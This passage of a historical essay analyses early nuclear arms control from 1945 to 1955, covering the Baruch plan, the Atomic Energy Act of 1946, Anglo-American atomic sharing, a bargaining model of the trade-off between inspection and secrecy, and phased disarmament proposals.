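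Hardly any forecasters allowed for espionage. The Soviets had well-placed agents in the Manhattan Project, and Groves knew more about this than the other forecasters, but he seems to have left it out of his estimates. The Office of Reports and Estimates denied that the spying had helped the Soviets at all, and the CIA still held this view in 1950. It is hard to say how much time the spies saved. The American consultants had thought that theory might save a year or so, and the spies delivered more than theory. Their help could explain some of the error in the five-year forecasts, but probably not most of the error in a twenty-year forecast.

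The forecasters also meant different things by "having a bomb". Some were probably thinking of a first test and others of a usable stockpile, and Gordin suspects that this vagueness helped so many of them to agree on five years. They were still saying five years in 1947 and 1949.

### Why some monopolies last longer

Other military monopolies have ended at very different speeds. Germany built its own all-big-gun battleships within a few years of Britain's *Dreadnought*, and the Soviet Union developed a hydrogen bomb within a few years of the United States. American stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar, had no foreign equivalent in service for decades.

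Much of the difference probably comes from what the follower already has. Germany had shipyards and gun works, and the Soviet Union had a nuclear industry by the time it needed a hydrogen bomb. A stealth aircraft depends on coatings, precise manufacture and computing that a rival can't easily copy from a photograph. The United States also kept improving its designs, so a rival that matched the first one was still behind. A country facing stealth aircraft can also spend on radar and missiles instead of copying the aircraft, whereas in 1945 there was no comparable defence against an atomic bomb.

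The Soviet Union lacked the industry needed to build an atomic bomb, which should have prolonged the American monopoly. But Hiroshima had shown everyone that a bomb was possible, and the American government published an official account of the project. A follower also didn't need to match American improvements, because even one crude bomb was worth having. Gordin notes that no country has yet built a bomb faster than the United States, which took three and a half years. The Soviets took about four years after Stalin decided in 1945 to push for one. The American lead therefore lasted about as long as a determined government needed to build the industry.

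### What the United States had in the meantime

The arsenal that the United States offered to give up was very small. The table gives year-end figures from the US Department of Energy (DOE). The last column is a rough calculation based on the Franck group's estimate that a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT would destroy about three square miles of a city.

| Year | Bombs | Total yield (megatons) | City area destroyed if every bomb hit (square miles) |
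|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 27 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 39 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 150 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 510 |

When Baruch addressed the commission in June 1946, the United States had between two and nine bombs. Even these figures may overstate the arsenal, because in early 1947 it probably consisted of parts for about seven bombs, none fully assembled.

Franck and colleagues thought that destroying a hundred well-chosen blocks of five square miles each would be a staggering blow to the United States. The American stockpile could not have done comparable damage to the Soviet Union until 1949, the year the monopoly ended, and then only if every bomber had got through. The Soviet Union also had more room to disperse its industry. A few bombs could still have destroyed the centre of Moscow, and the Soviet government could not safely assume that the secret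 stockpile was small. But for most of the negotiations, America's decisive capability was more a prospect than a fact, and the prospect depended on continued production. In a late 1945 memorandum on what to do with the bombs in the meantime, Bush and Groves both assumed that the country would go on making at least the explosive material, although they disagreed widely about how long the monopoly would last.

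### The closing window

On 11 September 1945 Stimson urged Truman to approach the Soviets soon. In his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945), he estimated that they would need four to twenty years to build a bomb, but he thought the exact number mattered less than whether they would be willing partners when they got it. He suggested that the United States stop making bombs if the Soviet Union and Britain would do the same, and impound its existing ones if all three agreed that none would use a bomb without the others' consent. He accepted that this might let the Soviets start production a little sooner. His successor, Robert Patterson, agreed, and wrote in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* that the twenty-year outer limit should guide American policy.

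Expecting a twenty-year monopoly can also be a reason to wait. Groves told a public meeting in December 1945 that the bomb was a problem for the audience's grandchildren, and someone who believes that will not hurry to give it up. A leader that expects a short monopoly has more reason to make an offer, but the offer is worth less to the follower, which can wait and get its own bomb.

Suppose the follower would need *T* years to build a bomb if it refused the deal, and the leader would keep its bombs until the end of a transition lasting *S* years. The deal then shortens the leader's monopoly by *T* − *S* years. With a forecast of twenty years and a five-year transition, the leader gives up fifteen years of monopoly. With a forecast of four years and the same transition, it gains a year because the follower has stopped its own project. Under Gromyko's sequence, the leader would lose almost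 all of *T* at once, so the two sides' preferred sequences differ most when the expected monopoly is long.

### What the follower could expect from waiting

We again assume that the transition takes five years. If the Soviet Union accepted in 1946 and the plan worked, it would spend five years without bombs while the United States had them, and then nobody would have any. If it refused, it would spend *T* years in that position.

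The Soviet Union also had to consider the chance that the United States would stall. Let *p* be the chance that the transition finishes, and suppose that any failure comes at the end of the fifth year, leaving the Soviets to restart a frozen project that still needs *T* years. Accepting the offer then means an expected 5 + (1 − *p*)*T* years of exposure, compared with *T* years for refusing, so accepting is better only if *p* is greater than 5/*T*.

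| Assumed date of the first Soviet bomb | Years of waiting from 1946 | Chance of completion needed to justify accepting |
|---|---|---|
| The actual date, 1949 | 3 | No chance is high enough |
| The early end of the October 1946 estimate, 1950 | 4 | No chance is high enough |
| Bethe and Seitz, 1951 | 5 | Even certainty only makes the options equal |
| The late end of the October 1946 estimate, 1953 | 7 | More than 71 per cent |
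| The longest forecast in the Acheson-Lilienthal study, 1966 | 20 | More than 25 per cent |

The calculation is crude, and some of what it omits favours accepting. One bomb would not have ended the Soviet Union's exposure. The CIA expected it to have at most twenty by 1955, while the United States had 841 by 1952. If the Soviets cared about drawing even, the Franck group's eight or ten years is the better figure for *T*, and the required chance falls to between 50 and 63 per cent. A completed deal would also have spared them an expensive arms race. But the calculation gives no value to owning a bomb, which Stalin clearly wanted.

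Each side also had its own value for *T*. An American who believed Groves would have thought the United States was offering to give up fifteen years of monopoly, and would have found the Soviet refusal baffling or sinister. Stalin knew about his mines and his spies, so he had reason to expect a much shorter wait, though he can't have been sure of it. The 1948 *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* mentions a report that the highest Soviet authority was seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947.

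A leader that expects a short monopoly can improve its offer by shortening the transition. A follower four years from a bomb should accept a two-year transition if it thinks the transition is more likely than not to be completed. It is doubtful that an authority could have found the world's uranium and taken over the plants in two years. The Americans did not specify the length of the transition, *S*, so the Soviets could not use it to value the offer.

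Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, consider any one of several causes enough to have made the talks fail, but delay still made the American offer worse for the Soviet Union. In July 1948 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb in five years. By that estimate, a five-year transition starting then would have saved the Soviet Union no time, even if it had been certain that the Americans would complete it.

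## 1945 to 1958: American law and politics against sharing

Truman could not decide on his own whether the United States would complete a transition. The Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, and the Senate of 1946 had 96 members, so 33 of them could have defeated any treaty Baruch negotiated. Congress also decided who could see atomic information, and it was still writing the law on access when Baruch made his offer.

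### The senators' protest

Opposition in the Senate began before there was an American plan. In December 1945, Byrnes was about to go to Moscow to seek Soviet support for the UN commission, whose list of tasks began with exchanging basic science and ended with inspection. According to TIME's *International Safety in a Package*, leading senators warned him that this would release far too much information before there were real safeguards. They wanted a single package that included inspection and control from the beginning.

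The senators had naturally read the list of tasks as a timetable because it referred to "separate stages". On that timetable, the United States would share its science first, and inspectors would arrive last, after the bombs were gone. When the Moscow communiqué kept the wording, Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican senator from Michigan, went to the White House to protest. Truman promised him that the United States would release no atomic secrets until a full security system was in effect. The State Department assured him that the stages were meant to be simultaneous.

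These assurances are hard to reconcile with the policy. The Moscow text put the stages one after another, and the schedule that Acheson's committee proposed three months later would have released some information while governments were still discussing the plan. The promise and the plan are compatible if "secrets" meant only the design of the bomb, but Vandenberg may well have thought he had been promised more. Before the talks opened, Truman had arguably committed himself to a stricter sequence than the one his officials were about to draft.

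Wu describes a public that was clamouring to bring American soldiers home, and in which many people thought the bomb made the country strong enough without them. People who believed that were unlikely to press senators to share it. The Senate's special committee on atomic energy argued for five months about what to do, and TIME's *The Congress* reported that its members agreed only that the United States should keep the secret. Scientists told them that there was no secret to keep, but the senators went on to argue about whether civilians or soldiers should guard the secret.

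### What the Act allowed

In February 1946 Truman wrote to the committee's chairman, Brien McMahon, that any new agency should be able to carry out international agreements "at once" (Truman 1946). Truman signed the resulting law on 1 August, seven weeks after Baruch's speech.

In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the U.S. Congress put the country's bombs, plants and fissile material under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, separate from the UN commission of the same name. It also created a category called *restricted data*, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material to generate power. The American commission could remove an item from the category only if it judged that publishing the item would not harm national security. This worked for basic science, which could go to everyone, but was little help to a president who wanted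 to show a plant design to one foreign government in confidence.

Anyone who disclosed restricted data in order to injure the United States or to help "any foreign nation," including a friendly one, could get twenty years in prison and a $20,000 fine. If the offender had meant to injure the United States, the jury could recommend life imprisonment or death. Someone who only had reason to believe that the disclosure would have either effect could get ten years.

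Congress dealt separately with information on industrial uses. In the Act's statement of purpose, it copied the promise of November 1945 to share this information as soon as enforceable safeguards "can be devised". But the operative section prohibited any exchange until Congress itself had declared, by joint resolution, that such safeguards "have been established". This test was much harder to meet, because negotiators can devise a system of safeguards in a year or two, but establishing it also requires recruiting inspectors and getting them into the mines.

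None of this made Baruch's offer illegal, because Congress provided that a later treaty, or an international agreement that Congress approved, would override any conflicting part of the Act. The inclusion of agreements suggests that ordinary majorities in both houses might have been enough, even against the 33 senators who could block a treaty. I doubt that any administration would have risked this on so important a matter, since the senators would have seen it as an attempt to evade them.

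The table shows who in Washington could have authorised the main steps of a sharing plan.

| Step | Position under the Act | Who could authorise it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic science | Allowed if publication was safe | The American commission |
| Give another country industrial know-how | Prohibited | Congress, by declaring that safeguards existed, or by approving an agreement; the Senate, by approving a treaty |
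| Send fissile material to a foreign government | Prohibited | Congress or the Senate, by approving an agreement or treaty |
| Stop making bombs | Allowed, since production needed the President's consent at least once a year | The President |
| Produce less fissile material | Allowed, since the President set the quantity at least once a year | The President |

So Truman needed Congress's approval to release most of the information that Acheson's committee had planned to share before the final stage, but he did not need it for a halt in bomb production, which the Soviet Union had much more reason to want. To get the halt that Baruch's aide Lindsay considered, he could have withheld his annual consent to production. Congress might have been furious and could have passed a new law, but the existing law does not explain why no American offered a halt.

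The override also lasted only while the treaty was in force. If the treaty had collapsed halfway, the American secrecy rules would have returned at once, but the Soviet Union could not have made secret again what surveyors had learned about its uranium.

### Britain as a test of American promises

Britain had better promises from the United States than the Soviet Union was ever likely to get. Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations* lists three of them for his State Department colleagues. In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill arranged to exchange research fully and to share information on large plants case by case, where the wartime project needed it. According to a record of their talk at Hyde Park in September 1944, they went further and decided that full collaboration for military and commercial purposes should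 continue after the defeat of Japan unless both sides agreed to end it. On 16 November 1945, the day after their public declaration on international control, Truman, Attlee and Mackenzie King signed a short memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy.

Britain soon announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium and asked for American help. The Americans worried about putting such plants in a country so exposed to attack. They also pointed out that the UN Charter required members to register new agreements, so a new deal with Britain would become public and might damage the talks on international control. The joint committee handling these matters deadlocked on 15 April 1946.

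Attlee appealed to Truman the next day. *Control of Atomic Weapons*, an extract from Truman's memoirs, reprints much of his reply of 20 April. Truman told Attlee that the November memorandum did not oblige the United States to help build a plant, and that he would not have signed it if anyone had told him it did. He added that he did not want people to say that he had proposed international control and then, the next morning, agreed to help another country build an atomic plant.

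Attlee answered in June with a long account of what Britain had contributed. He wrote that Britain had given its early research to the American project in the belief that it would receive the resulting knowledge in return. He asked why the two countries should go on pooling raw materials but not information. Truman did not reply immediately, because by then he could not state a policy to Britain until Congress had acted.

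Truman was probably right about the Quebec Agreement, because its provision for sharing plant designs was tied to finishing the wartime project. The Hyde Park record favours Attlee much more clearly, but it recorded a conversation with a president who had since died. Truman doesn't mention it in the parts of his reply that he reprints. To support his reading of the November memorandum, Attlee urged Mackenzie King to take a strong position on what it meant, but a State Department (1946) note reports that King declined.

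The break with Britain began before the Act, though people often blame the Act for it. Truman refused more than three months before he signed it, and Attlee complained that the supply of information had stopped when the war ended. The Act made the refusal much harder to reverse. In June 1947 the British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, told the American ambassador, Douglas, that people in London felt Washington had not observed the Quebec and Hyde Park arrangements. Douglas answered that legislation bound his government. That year, according to a State Department record, the British diplomat Roger Makins asked only for as much cooperation as existing American law allowed.

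Britain did regain some exchange of information, mainly because the United States needed uranium. Under an interim arrangement of July 1946, the two countries split new ore equally. Britain accumulated more than it could use, while the United States ran short. In November 1947 the Americans consulted Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and reopened talks, mostly to get more ore. The resulting arrangement of January 1948 gave the United States most of the available uranium. In return, Britain received information in nine agreed areas, as far as American law permitted.

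This is discouraging for a follower in a controls-first order. Britain had leverage because it held ore the United States wanted. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have put its ore under international control in the first stage and then relied on promises. But Truman refused Britain partly because helping it would have undercut the offer of international control, and a charitable Soviet official who knew about the refusal could have taken it as a sign that the offer was serious.

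### How exchange reopened

Congress guarded its position closely in the following years. In July 1949 McMahon telephoned Acheson, by then secretary of state, about a recent meeting at the White House. Acheson (1949) noted in *Memo of Telephone Conversation* that two Republican senators, William Knowland and Eugene Millikin, had offered to resign from the Joint Committee, and that Vandenberg was also upset. According to State Department minutes from the same year, Knowland warned that other members of Congress might try to prohibit all exchange of atomic information. He thought he could stop them if he could tell them that the President felt unable to act without Congress.

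The Soviet test in August 1949 ended the monopoly that the law had been protecting, but Congress still moved slowly. *Public Law 235* (1951) allowed the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission to share restricted data on ores, reactors and the production of fissile material, but still not on weapon design. The commissioners had to be unanimous, the recipient had to have adequate security, and the President had to approve in writing after advice from the National Security Council. The Joint Committee then had to receive thirty days' notice while Congress was in session.

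The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 (*Public Law 703*, 1954) was a larger change. According to Buck, a historian at the Department of Energy, it enabled the United States to share the new technology with other nations. By then the government wanted allies, and business wanted a nuclear industry. The encyclopedia article *Atomic Energy Acts* adds that Republicans on the Joint Committee had been drafting amendments since 1950 and gained a sympathetic president when Eisenhower took office. In 1958 Congress allowed the exchange of weapon design information with an ally that had already made substantial progress on its own. In practice this meant Britain, which by then had tested both atomic and hydrogen bombs.

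Congress never declared that the international safeguards it had asked for in 1946 were in place. Instead, after the United States lost its monopoly, Congress exempted allies from its rule against sharing, and the most sensitive information went to the ally that needed it least.

### Whether the limits hurt the offer

Wu thinks the Act's civilian commission and its provision letting treaties override it may have shown other governments that the United States was prepared to accept international control, but that its secrecy provisions may have made them doubt the country would ever give up its monopoly.

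Ratification gives less reason to doubt the American offer than it first appears to, because the majority on the UN commission wanted one treaty for the whole programme, and the Senate would therefore have voted before the Soviet Union opened anything. Approval by two thirds of the Senate would also have been a much stronger signal than Baruch's word. The greater risk would have come later. A five-year transition would have spanned at least two congressional elections, and under American law Congress can override an earlier treaty by passing a new statute. The Soviet Union would have opened its mines after one Congress's vote and then depended on a later Congress for what it had been promised in return. Stalin could also have changed his mind, without needing anyone's approval, whereas an American reversal would at least have been public.

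The opposite argument is that domestic limits can help a negotiator. If the other side can see that the Senate would reject a softer deal, it has little reason to press for one and is more likely to believe that the terms offered are final. This argument holds reasonably well for information, since after August 1946 nobody could sensibly expect the United States to hand over plant designs as a gesture of goodwill.

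The Act does not explain well why the United States set no date for giving up its bombs. Nothing in it stopped Baruch from proposing a treaty with such a date, and Truman could have halted production himself. There is also little sign that Truman wanted to go further than Congress would let him. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that by the middle of 1946 his administration had given up whatever hope it had of international control. A president who wanted a deal could have asked Congress to endorse a dated schedule in advance, which would have answered much of the Soviet complaint, but Truman's promise to Vandenberg would have made that request very difficult.

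## 1946 to 1960: the cost of inspection to the side that must open first

American senators worried about the secrets their country might give away, but the American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open up first, because the authority was to begin with the world's uranium and thorium. In the text reproduced by Atomic Archive, the consultants wanted the authority to run "continuous surveys" and to have "the most complete knowledge of the world geology of these materials." The duty was formally equal, since surveyors would have visited American deposits too.

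In practice, foreign surveyors would have revealed much more about the Soviet Union than about the United States. They would have learned little in the United States that they could not find in a library. Anyone could buy American geological maps, and the consultants' own published report named the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford and the laboratory at Los Alamos. The UN commission's scientific committee took most of its facts from that report and the official American account of the bomb project. The Soviet Union had published almost nothing comparable. The United States would have made its main concessions later. The consultants accepted, in another passage on Atomic Archive, that their plan would probably speed up the end of the American monopoly, because the United States would eventually have to share its knowledge and plants with the authority.

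Starting with ore made technical sense. The historian Alex Wellerstein points out in an article from Los Alamos National Laboratory that no amount of knowledge will produce a bomb without uranium. The order was therefore not necessarily a trick, even though it favoured the side that kept its bombs.

Inspection thorough enough to show compliance may also reveal information an attacker could use. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the *transparency-security trade-off* and argue that it is the main obstacle to arms control.

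### What secrecy was worth to Moscow

The war had wrecked much of Soviet industry. Between 1946 and 1954 hardly any foreigners except diplomats and communists could enter the country. The historian Adam Ulam argued that the government was mainly hiding its weakness, rather than its police state, which most people abroad already knew about. Until it had a bomb, its reputation for military strength was its main answer to the American bomb, and foreigners who travelled freely might have damaged that reputation.

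Soviet secrecy also hid potential bombing targets. Soviet delegates complained that the majority's plan would give UN inspectors, and through them American commanders, "a complete map of military objectives within the Soviet Union." The complaint was useful propaganda, but it was also a fair worry. Surveyors looking for uranium would have seen railways, power lines and factories along the way. Such information mattered because the United States had at most nine atomic bombs in 1946 and could not waste one on the wrong town.

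The Soviet bomb project probably benefited most from secrecy. Western analysts expected the first Soviet bomb years later than it came, partly because they underestimated the Soviet uranium supply. A uranium survey would have corrected that mistake fairly quickly. If the inspection agreement had then collapsed, the United States would have known that it needed to hurry, and perhaps which plants to attack.

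Under a treaty that bans national bomb projects, a government has no right to hide one, but it can reasonably want to hide its weaknesses and the sites an enemy would target. Either motive would lead it to turn inspectors away, so outsiders can't easily tell which one it has.

Some Americans also hoped inspection would do more than enforce the treaty. John McCloy suggested to Acheson's committee that the plan might be a way "to alter Russia's closed society." Acheson discouraged the idea, but Stalin had reason to suspect that somebody in Washington held it.

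### The inspections on offer

In its first report, the majority of the UN Atomic Energy Commission wanted inspectors to have "unimpeded rights of ingress, egress, and access" in every participating country. The second report, in September 1947, made 21 proposals about inspections and surveys, six of them about searching for secret plants. The commission's *Index to the Three Reports of the Atomic Energy Commission* (1949) lists the kinds of flights the commission had in mind: routine surveys of areas known to contain ore, spot surveys, and surveys where inspectors suspected secret work.

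The majority tried to limit the intrusion by requiring a warrant or special consent for some searches. A warrant can stop inspectors from searching without a reason, but they can still remember what they see during an authorized search.

The American consultants had hoped to avoid much of this. They thought a large force of foreign inspectors would be "as obnoxious to Americans as to any others," and they wanted the authority to own the dangerous plants so that nobody would have to judge what a national plant was for. Acheson told John Hancock, one of Baruch's aides, that the Russians would not accept a plan that relied mainly on inspection. But ownership would have placed the authority's managers permanently inside the Soviet Union, which would have revealed almost as much as inspection.

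The Soviet Union proposed its own controls on 11 June 1947. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *United Nations Atomic Energy News* (1947) lists them as inspection of mines and production plants, accounting for atomic materials, and investigations of violations of the ban. Because visits would be periodic and limited to declared sites, a host government would have known roughly what inspectors would see and when. This would have protected its other secrets well, but, as the majority complained, inspectors would have had little access to undeclared plants.

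The table compares what the main kinds of inspection would probably have revealed in each country, apart from compliance.

| Inspection | In the United States | In the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of ore deposits | Little that was not public | A uranium supply that Western analysts underestimated |
| Visits to declared atomic plants | Details of plant design, which the Soviet Union wanted | Where the plants were and how far the project had got |
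| Aerial surveys | Little about geography, more about military bases | Railways, airfields and factories that were missing from Western maps |
| Searches for secret plants | Military and industrial secrets at the places searched | The same, and signs of economic weakness |

### Open Skies

The second trial came in July 1955, when President Eisenhower proposed what became known as Open Skies at a summit in Geneva. To reduce the fear of surprise attack, the United States and the Soviet Union would exchange plans of their military establishments and let each other photograph their territory from the air. Neither country would have had to give up any weapons, so the offer largely isolated the question of what a country would lose by opening itself to inspection.

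Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, dismissed Eisenhower's 1955 Open Skies proposal as espionage. By then the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons, but it had far fewer than the United States and was still much more secretive. It could learn much about American bases from newspapers and published maps, so aerial photographs would have been more useful to Washington than to Moscow.

The American government knew about this asymmetry, and it understood why a country might want to delay opening up when its own secrets were at stake. In the online appendix to their article, Coe and Vaynman describe a 1951 CIA estimate on the exchange of military information between the two countries. The CIA analysts thought the United States would gain more incidental information from inspection than the Soviet Union would, because Soviet society was closed. The exception was atomic research, where they expected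 detailed inspection to help the Soviet Union considerably. They also recommended limits on inspecting technical data, partly to avoid "premature disclosure in an earlier phase of information reserved for a later phase."

It is harder to say whether Eisenhower expected Khrushchev to accept Open Skies. Coe and Vaynman report that American officials, confident that the Soviets would refuse, sometimes proposed inspections they would not have considered safe for the United States. They do not say that Open Skies was one of these proposals.

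The United States then took many of the photographs without permission. Its U-2 spy planes began flying over the Soviet Union in July 1956 and continued until a Soviet missile brought one down on 1 May 1960. That August the Americans recovered their first film from a reconnaissance satellite. The U-2 flights gave Khrushchev's charge some support, because the government that had offered mutual photography wanted the pictures whether or not it gave any in return.

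Satellites also made refusing inspection less valuable. Once they could photograph an airfield, keeping inspectors out hid only what was under a roof. Later agreements limited missile silos and submarines, which the superpowers could count from above without admitting anyone to a factory.

### The trade-off as a model

Coe and Vaynman ask why two sides in an arms race don't agree to keep the same balance of power and spend less, which would leave both better off. Fear of cheating is only part of the answer. A state could let inspectors in to show that it isn't cheating, so something must make it unwilling to do so.

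In the model, state A does the monitoring and state B might arm. Each year they divide something worth 1. A either offers a division or ends the bargaining with a costly action, such as war or an arms race. B chooses whether to open itself to inspection and whether to accept the offer. If B accepts, it can secretly invest in arms at cost *k*. The investment succeeds with probability λ, and both states learn of any success. If it fails, A detects the attempt with probability τ, which is higher when B is open. There are no false alarms. Openness may also improve A's prospects in a conflict and worsen B's.

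A deal has to meet two requirements. The first is that inspection must be informative enough to deter B from cheating:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ −*k* + δλ(*W* − *V*)

Here δ is how much next year counts compared with this one, *S* is what the deal saves compared with a breakdown, *W* is what B can expect once it has the new arms, and *V* is what B can expect if A catches and punishes it. The left side is B's expected loss from cheating, and the right side is its expected gain. The inequality sets a minimum for τ.

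The second requirement is that inspection must be safe enough for B. If inspectors learn too much, A will do better by attacking or racing than by keeping the deal:

1 + δ*W*ₐ − *k* + δ[λ*W* + (1 − λ)*V*₀] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

*W*ₐ is what A can expect from a conflict with an opened B, *V*₀ is what B can expect if it expels the inspectors and has not yet armed, and the right side is the total value of lasting peace. If A's and B's best alternatives add up to more than that total, no division will keep both in the deal. Because *W*ₐ rises as inspection becomes more revealing, the inequality sets a maximum for τ.

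If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no level of inspection will work. But if inspection reveals nothing of military use, a deal is always possible in the model, even when B could arm quickly and A would respond slowly. A would see any cheating at once and be no worse off than without a deal.

The trade-off is worse when the banned item is small or looks like a civilian product, because inspectors then have to visit more places. It is also worse when the host keeps other secrets in those places.

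Coe and Vaynman's cases mostly fit their argument. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors in Iraq needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to an office that hid weapons work and guarded him. The CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing visits, and American officials took the obstruction as evidence of guilt.

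Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not armies or air forces. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have exposed how low its stocks were, and France might then have doubted British promises to defend it.

The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited launchers in the SALT I agreements of 1972, which the appendix misdates to 1979. Coe and Vaynman credit the arrival of satellites for the change. But satellites had been returning pictures since 1960, so better coverage and the shift from counting missiles to counting launchers must have mattered more. The superpowers accepted inspectors in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, after the Americans devised a sensor that could detect a banned missile leaving a factory while revealing little about permitted ones.

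### The model applied to 1946

Let A be the United States and B the Soviet Union. Nobody can measure the quantities involved, so the numbers here are invented to illustrate how the requirements interact. If δ is 0.9, lasting peace is worth 10 in total. In an arms race that starts before the Soviet Union has a bomb, the United States gets 6.5, the Soviet Union gets 3, and the remaining 0.5 is wasted. Once the Soviet Union has a bomb, it can expect 5.5. It has a one in five chance of getting one in any year, and trying reduces its payoff by 0.15 a year.

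If inspection revealed nothing useful to an attacker, the first requirement would be 0.09 + 0.36τ ≥ 0.30, so inspectors would need at least a 58 per cent chance of catching a year's cheating. The second requirement is 4 + 0.9*W*ₐ ≤ 10, so *W*ₐ can be at most 6.67. *W*ₐ starts at 6.5, so the Soviet Union can safely reveal information worth only about 0.17 to the United States.

Suppose that spies alone would have a 10 per cent chance of detecting a violation, and that raising that chance by each further 10 percentage points requires inspections that shift some of the expected value of a conflict from the Soviet Union to the United States.

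| Shift for each extra 10 points of detection | Lowest chance of detection that deters cheating | Highest chance that is safe for the inspected side | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 61% | 100% | Yes |
| 0.02 | 64% | 93% | Yes |
| 0.03 | 67% | 66% | No, but only just |
| 0.05 | 74% | 43% | No |

(The minimum rises down the table because the United States, with better prospects in a conflict, would offer the Soviet Union less for complying, and a smaller reward needs closer watching to protect it.)

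Other things being equal, a country that has already published its maps belongs near the top of the table, and a closed country belongs near the bottom. The same inspection could therefore be acceptable to one and not to the other. With these numbers there is little room for a deal, because the arms race wastes only a twentieth of the total. A more wasteful race would leave more room.

The model leaves out the order of steps, which matters here. A map of Soviet factories is most dangerous in the hands of a country that can bomb them. If the United States had scrapped its bombs first, as Gromyko wanted, inspection would have been less dangerous to the Soviet Union, and it would have moved up the table. This is a better argument for the ban-first order than Gromyko's usual appeals to sovereignty. But a bomb is worth more to a cheater when the other side has none, so American disarmament would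 also have made cheating more tempting and raised the minimum level of inspection needed.

Soviet diplomats presented a disarmament proposal at the United Nations in 1959. They noted that foreign inspectors would need access to military sites, but that other countries could misuse what the inspectors learned until disarmament was complete. They suggested that inspection become more intrusive as disarmament advanced, a principle that later plans for inspection by zones also tried to apply.

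### Other explanations for the refusal

The trade-off can't explain the whole Soviet refusal in 1946. Stalin had begun a crash programme in August 1945 to build the bomb. If he wanted a bomb for its own sake, and not just for the concessions it might win, the model's basic bargain fails, because the United States had nothing comparable to offer him for going without one. Soviet delegates were also defending their veto, and they objected that an authority owning mines and plants could interfere with their economy, even if its inspectors never passed on what they saw.

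Soviet statements about inspection are also poor evidence of what the leadership feared. In July 1946 Gromyko told a UN committee that inspection was incompatible with sovereignty. According to the Wilson Center, the physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, an adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned Molotov and Beria that October that their position looked weak because they seemed to oppose verification altogether. Within weeks Stalin was publicly calling for strict international control. The military risk of inspection had probably not changed much by then, but the diplomatic harm from opposing it had become clearer.

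Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that internal Soviet discussions are hard to find, and much of their evidence about Soviet motives comes from American officials. According to a 1963 paper for the US disarmament agency, the main Soviet worry was that inspectors would find targets, and a second was having a rival authority on Soviet soil. Soviet behaviour is somewhat better evidence. In 1959 the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspections in the Antarctic Treaty while refusing compulsory ones for a nuclear test ban, so it did not object to inspectors on principle. But it had no factories, soldiers or citizens to shield in Antarctica, so the example doesn't help distinguish the fear of attack from the fear of losing control at home.

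A neutral inspectorate could in theory remove the trade-off by reporting only whether a state was complying, and the international authority Baruch proposed might have done this. Moscow assumed that American commanders would learn whatever the inspectors knew. It had no proof of this in 1946, but American intelligence later penetrated the UN inspection teams in Iraq, which suggests the assumption wasn't foolish.

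A government can also overestimate the harm inspection would do. In 1986 Soviet political leaders concluded that their generals had resisted inspectors largely to hide waste and disorganisation, and that admitting inspectors would barely affect the balance of power. The agencies that keep a government's secrets usually also advise it on the danger of revealing them, so Stalin may have heard exaggerated warnings too. He had better grounds for believing them, since in 1946 the country asking to inspect the Soviet Union had the only atomic bombs.

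## 1954 to 1962: balanced phased reduction schedules

The plans of the 1940s dealt only with atomic weapons, so only the United States had anything to destroy. By the 1950s both sides had bombs, though the United States had more than ten times as many, and the Soviet Union still had the larger army. Diplomats tried to balance the reductions by putting nuclear weapons and armies on the same schedule. The West would give up its nuclear weapons in step with Soviet cuts in soldiers and tanks, so that neither side gained an advantage at any stage.

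### The Anglo-French memorandum

Britain and France presented a schedule of this kind on 11 June 1954, to a UN subcommittee in which they negotiated in private with the United States, the Soviet Union and Canada. According to Hansard (1954), the record of the British parliament, it had three phases:

- Governments would set up an international control organ and put it in position.
- They would make half of the agreed cuts in conventional forces and stop making nuclear weapons.
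- They would make the rest of the cuts and eliminate all nuclear weapons.

The control organ would regulate the timing. Controls still came first, but the schedule partly met a complaint from each side. The West would give up its last bombs only as the Soviet Union finished cutting its forces, which addressed Vannevar Bush's worry about the Soviet army. The halt in bomb production, which the Americans had left undated in 1946, now had a place in the sequence.

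According to Hansard, Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, told the Commons in October that the Soviet government had at first refused to discuss the memorandum unless the West accepted an immediate and unconditional nuclear ban. The Soviet government also wanted every great power to cut its forces by a third. In a United Nations record, a delegate objected that the two demands together would have given the Soviet Union a perpetual advantage. The Soviet army would still have been larger after the cuts, and the West would have lost the nuclear weapons it relied on to make up the difference.

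On 30 September 1954 Andrei Vyshinsky dropped the Soviet demand for an unconditional ban and agreed to negotiate on the basis of the memorandum. According to *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament* (Clemens and Griffiths, 1965), a study for the US disarmament agency, Moscow returned to its old demands in February 1955 and abandoned them again in March.

By that spring the dispute over order had narrowed to what percentage of the conventional cuts had to be complete before nuclear weapons were eliminated. The West wanted all the cuts completed first. The Soviet Union wanted to eliminate the weapons at the start of the second stage of cuts, when half were complete. On 19 April Britain and France proposed 75 per cent as a compromise. The United States and Canada withheld their approval until they had seen the Soviet response.

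### The Soviet proposals of 10 May 1955

On 10 May the Soviet Union accepted the Western position on the timing of nuclear disarmament. It also accepted a single control organ and the Western ceilings of 1 to 1.5 million men for the United States, the Soviet Union and China and 650,000 each for Britain and France. The French delegate, Jules Moch, said the whole thing looked "too good to be true."

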